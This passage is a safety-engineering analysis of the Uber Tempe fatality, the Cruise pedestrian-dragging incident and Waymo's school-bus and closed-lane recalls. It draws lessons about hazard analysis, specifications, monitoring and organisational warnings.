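On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

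| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
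| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. The missing requirement concerned how the software used its detections. A limit on consecutive missed frames, like the one for the sorting arm, would not have exposed this problem, because the software never stopped detecting her.

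The software also had no built-in expectation that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from someone's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber's training course prepared operators for people crossing mid-block, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such crossings. So people at Uber knew about the hazard, but the software's specification did not cover it.

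The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second delay would have had a limited effect because the software also restricted how quickly braking could build up. At 5 m/s³, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking as soon as the software detected the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph, or to a little over 20 mph with the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash. There was a better chance of saving her in the four seconds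 before the software detected the emergency.

Volvo's standard emergency brake might have prevented the crash, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the experimental software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but in closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, a standard car also avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down significantly.

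The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also points out that people are very poor at watching automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer.

Uber had warnings about this. It had a camera pointing at each operator, and although it seldom checked the videos, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year. During that time it also cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Its self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan.

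The fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times. At 11.2 miles a lap, that is 560,000 miles, or about 0.2% of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to support a claim about fatality rates. The laps were also driven with an operator on board, so they provided little evidence of how the car would perform when the operator was inattentive.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and left Volvo's automatic braking switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This shows the fix works for the accident that prompted it, which is the easiest case to get right.

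### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). According to Smart Cities Dive, the Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph. Fortune (2024) reports that the car stopped, then began to pull over with her pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

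Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The software then misclassified the car's collision with her as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. According to Carrier Management (2024), the misclassification happened because the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

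Testing pedestrian detection on stored images would probably not have revealed the problem, because detection worked until the woman was thrown into the car's path. The dangerous step was pulling over, which was meant to make the situation safer. Pulling over after a minor side impact gets a car out of traffic, but it is an unsafe control action when somebody is underneath, like locking the sorting arm's joints on a trapped hand. An analyst who asked when "pull over" could cause harm would have had a reasonable chance of thinking of a trapped person, although this is easier to say in hindsight. A suitable constraint would keep the car still after any collision near a pedestrian until somebody had confirmed where the pedestrian was.

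Cruise then failed to pass the evidence on clearly. According to Cruise's own statement, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event for regulators, but transmission problems prevented some of them from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. The review did not establish that anyone meant to mislead the regulators. According to IoT World Today, it criticised leaders for being "fixated" on correcting reports that their car had caused the accident.

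The review's findings about motives deserve more caution than the NTSB's findings about Uber. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The practical effect of omitting the dragging is clearer, because a regulator who believes that the car hit someone and stayed where it was will ask about the first collision rather than about what every other car in the fleet does after a collision.

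### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing flashing red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and then drove on too early. According to Waymo's filing for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and a software release in August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a waiting car could calculate that it was in the school bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

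Each function was reasonable on its own. The update caused a problem in a feature that engineers had not meant to change, much as a slower network could make the arm's safety zone too small. Waymo might have caught the problem by repeating, on the new release, a closed-loop test with a bus that stays still for a minute.

Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event, which the company dates to 22 September. The company investigated an increase in such events in October, decided on a repair on 30 October and finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. In the meantime, NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, had opened an investigation after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The defect led to 12 citations and no collisions.

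Outsiders also noticed the problem independently of Waymo's monitoring. In an email to Waymo, an NHTSA official cites 19 incidents documented by Austin's school district, which had asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined because it considered its software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A temporary restriction would have meant fewer rides, but it would have protected the children even if the fixes had failed.

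On 12 January 2026, two months after the repair, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different sequence of events. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

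The November repair addressed a different cause of the same hazard. Engineers who start from the hazard "the car passes a bus that is loading children" would also ask what happens when a remote assistant makes a mistake. They might require a second person to confirm the assistant's answer before the car moves.

It is still uncertain whether Waymo has solved the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, because most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had installed the repair (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a violation does not always lead to a citation, as the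 first known event in 2025 showed.

### A repair that did not last

Waymo's cars have also driven into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

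Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. In June it installed software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide. It recalled 4,488 vehicles and had no final repair by the end of November. The autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in Waymo's crash statistics.

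The problem may have recurred because the June repair worked only for the kinds of closure the cars had met in spring, or because a later change weakened the repair. The number of incidents alone is not enough to tell which.

All the affected cars ran similar software, so engineers should count a cluster of seven entries on one day as closer to one independent result than to seven.

Waymo's immediate remedy was to keep its cars off freeways, which reduced their operating domain. It had imposed similar restrictions that spring, after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a repair. Such restrictions inconvenience passengers, but they work even when the company can't fully explain the failure, as long as it can tell when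 the dangerous condition applies.

### Comparing the failures

| Link | Uber | Cruise | Waymo, school buses | Waymo, closed lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Known to operators and trainers | A person trapped under the car, apparently not covered by the response | Known, since the cars did stop for buses | Known by April at the latest |
| Specification | Lost an object's history and did not expect crossings away from crosswalks | Allowed the car to pull over without knowing where the woman was | Let clearing the road override waiting | Could put other hazards ahead of the closure |
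| Evidence | Laps with an operator on board | Good tracking before the collision did not cover what followed | Earlier behaviour did not carry over to the August release | The June repair did not prevent the autumn incidents |
| Monitor | Volvo's brake off, operator distracted | Nothing stopped the manoeuvre in time | A remote assistant gave the wrong answer in January | Restrictions came after the first entries |
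| Warning | 18 operators had broken the phone rule | Regulators did not get a clear account of the dragging | Waymo declined to stay away at school times | Spring events led to a repair that proved inadequate |

A better hazard analysis could plausibly have caught the danger of pulling over with a person underneath, the conflict between clearing the road and waiting for a bus, and the loss of protection when Uber switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. In each case, a control action that is safe in one situation is dangerous in another. STPA is designed to find such actions, but analysts would still have had to think of the right situations.

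Some details, such as which rows of cones the cars would drive through, would have been much harder to predict and were discovered in operation. The woman's changing classification is only partly an example, because Uber might have found similar changes in recordings from its 50,000 laps if it had looked. A safety performance indicator that counted how often an object's classification changed could have prompted such a search before anyone was hurt.

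The organisational failures were Uber's weak supervision of its operators, Cruise's incomplete account to regulators and, arguably, Waymo's refusal to avoid school hours. Better perception would not have corrected any of these failures, though it might have made them matter less.

These cases all come from American roads, so they apply to the sorting cell only by analogy. A school bus in Austin has cameras that record any company's cars as they pass, but a near miss at the sorting arm may go unrecorded.

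Accidents chosen after the fact also can't show how often a risk-driven process succeeds. Suppose 100 companies build such machines and 90 of them do a thorough hazard analysis. Ten companies have a serious accident, five with the analysis and five without. The accident rate is then about 6% among companies that did the analysis and 50% among the rest, but somebody who read only the ten accident reports would find the analysis in half of them and might conclude that it makes no difference. Even the gap in accident rates might have another cause, since careful companies may also train their staff better. A fair estimate would need records from companies without accidents, including the hazards they removed before anybody got hurt.
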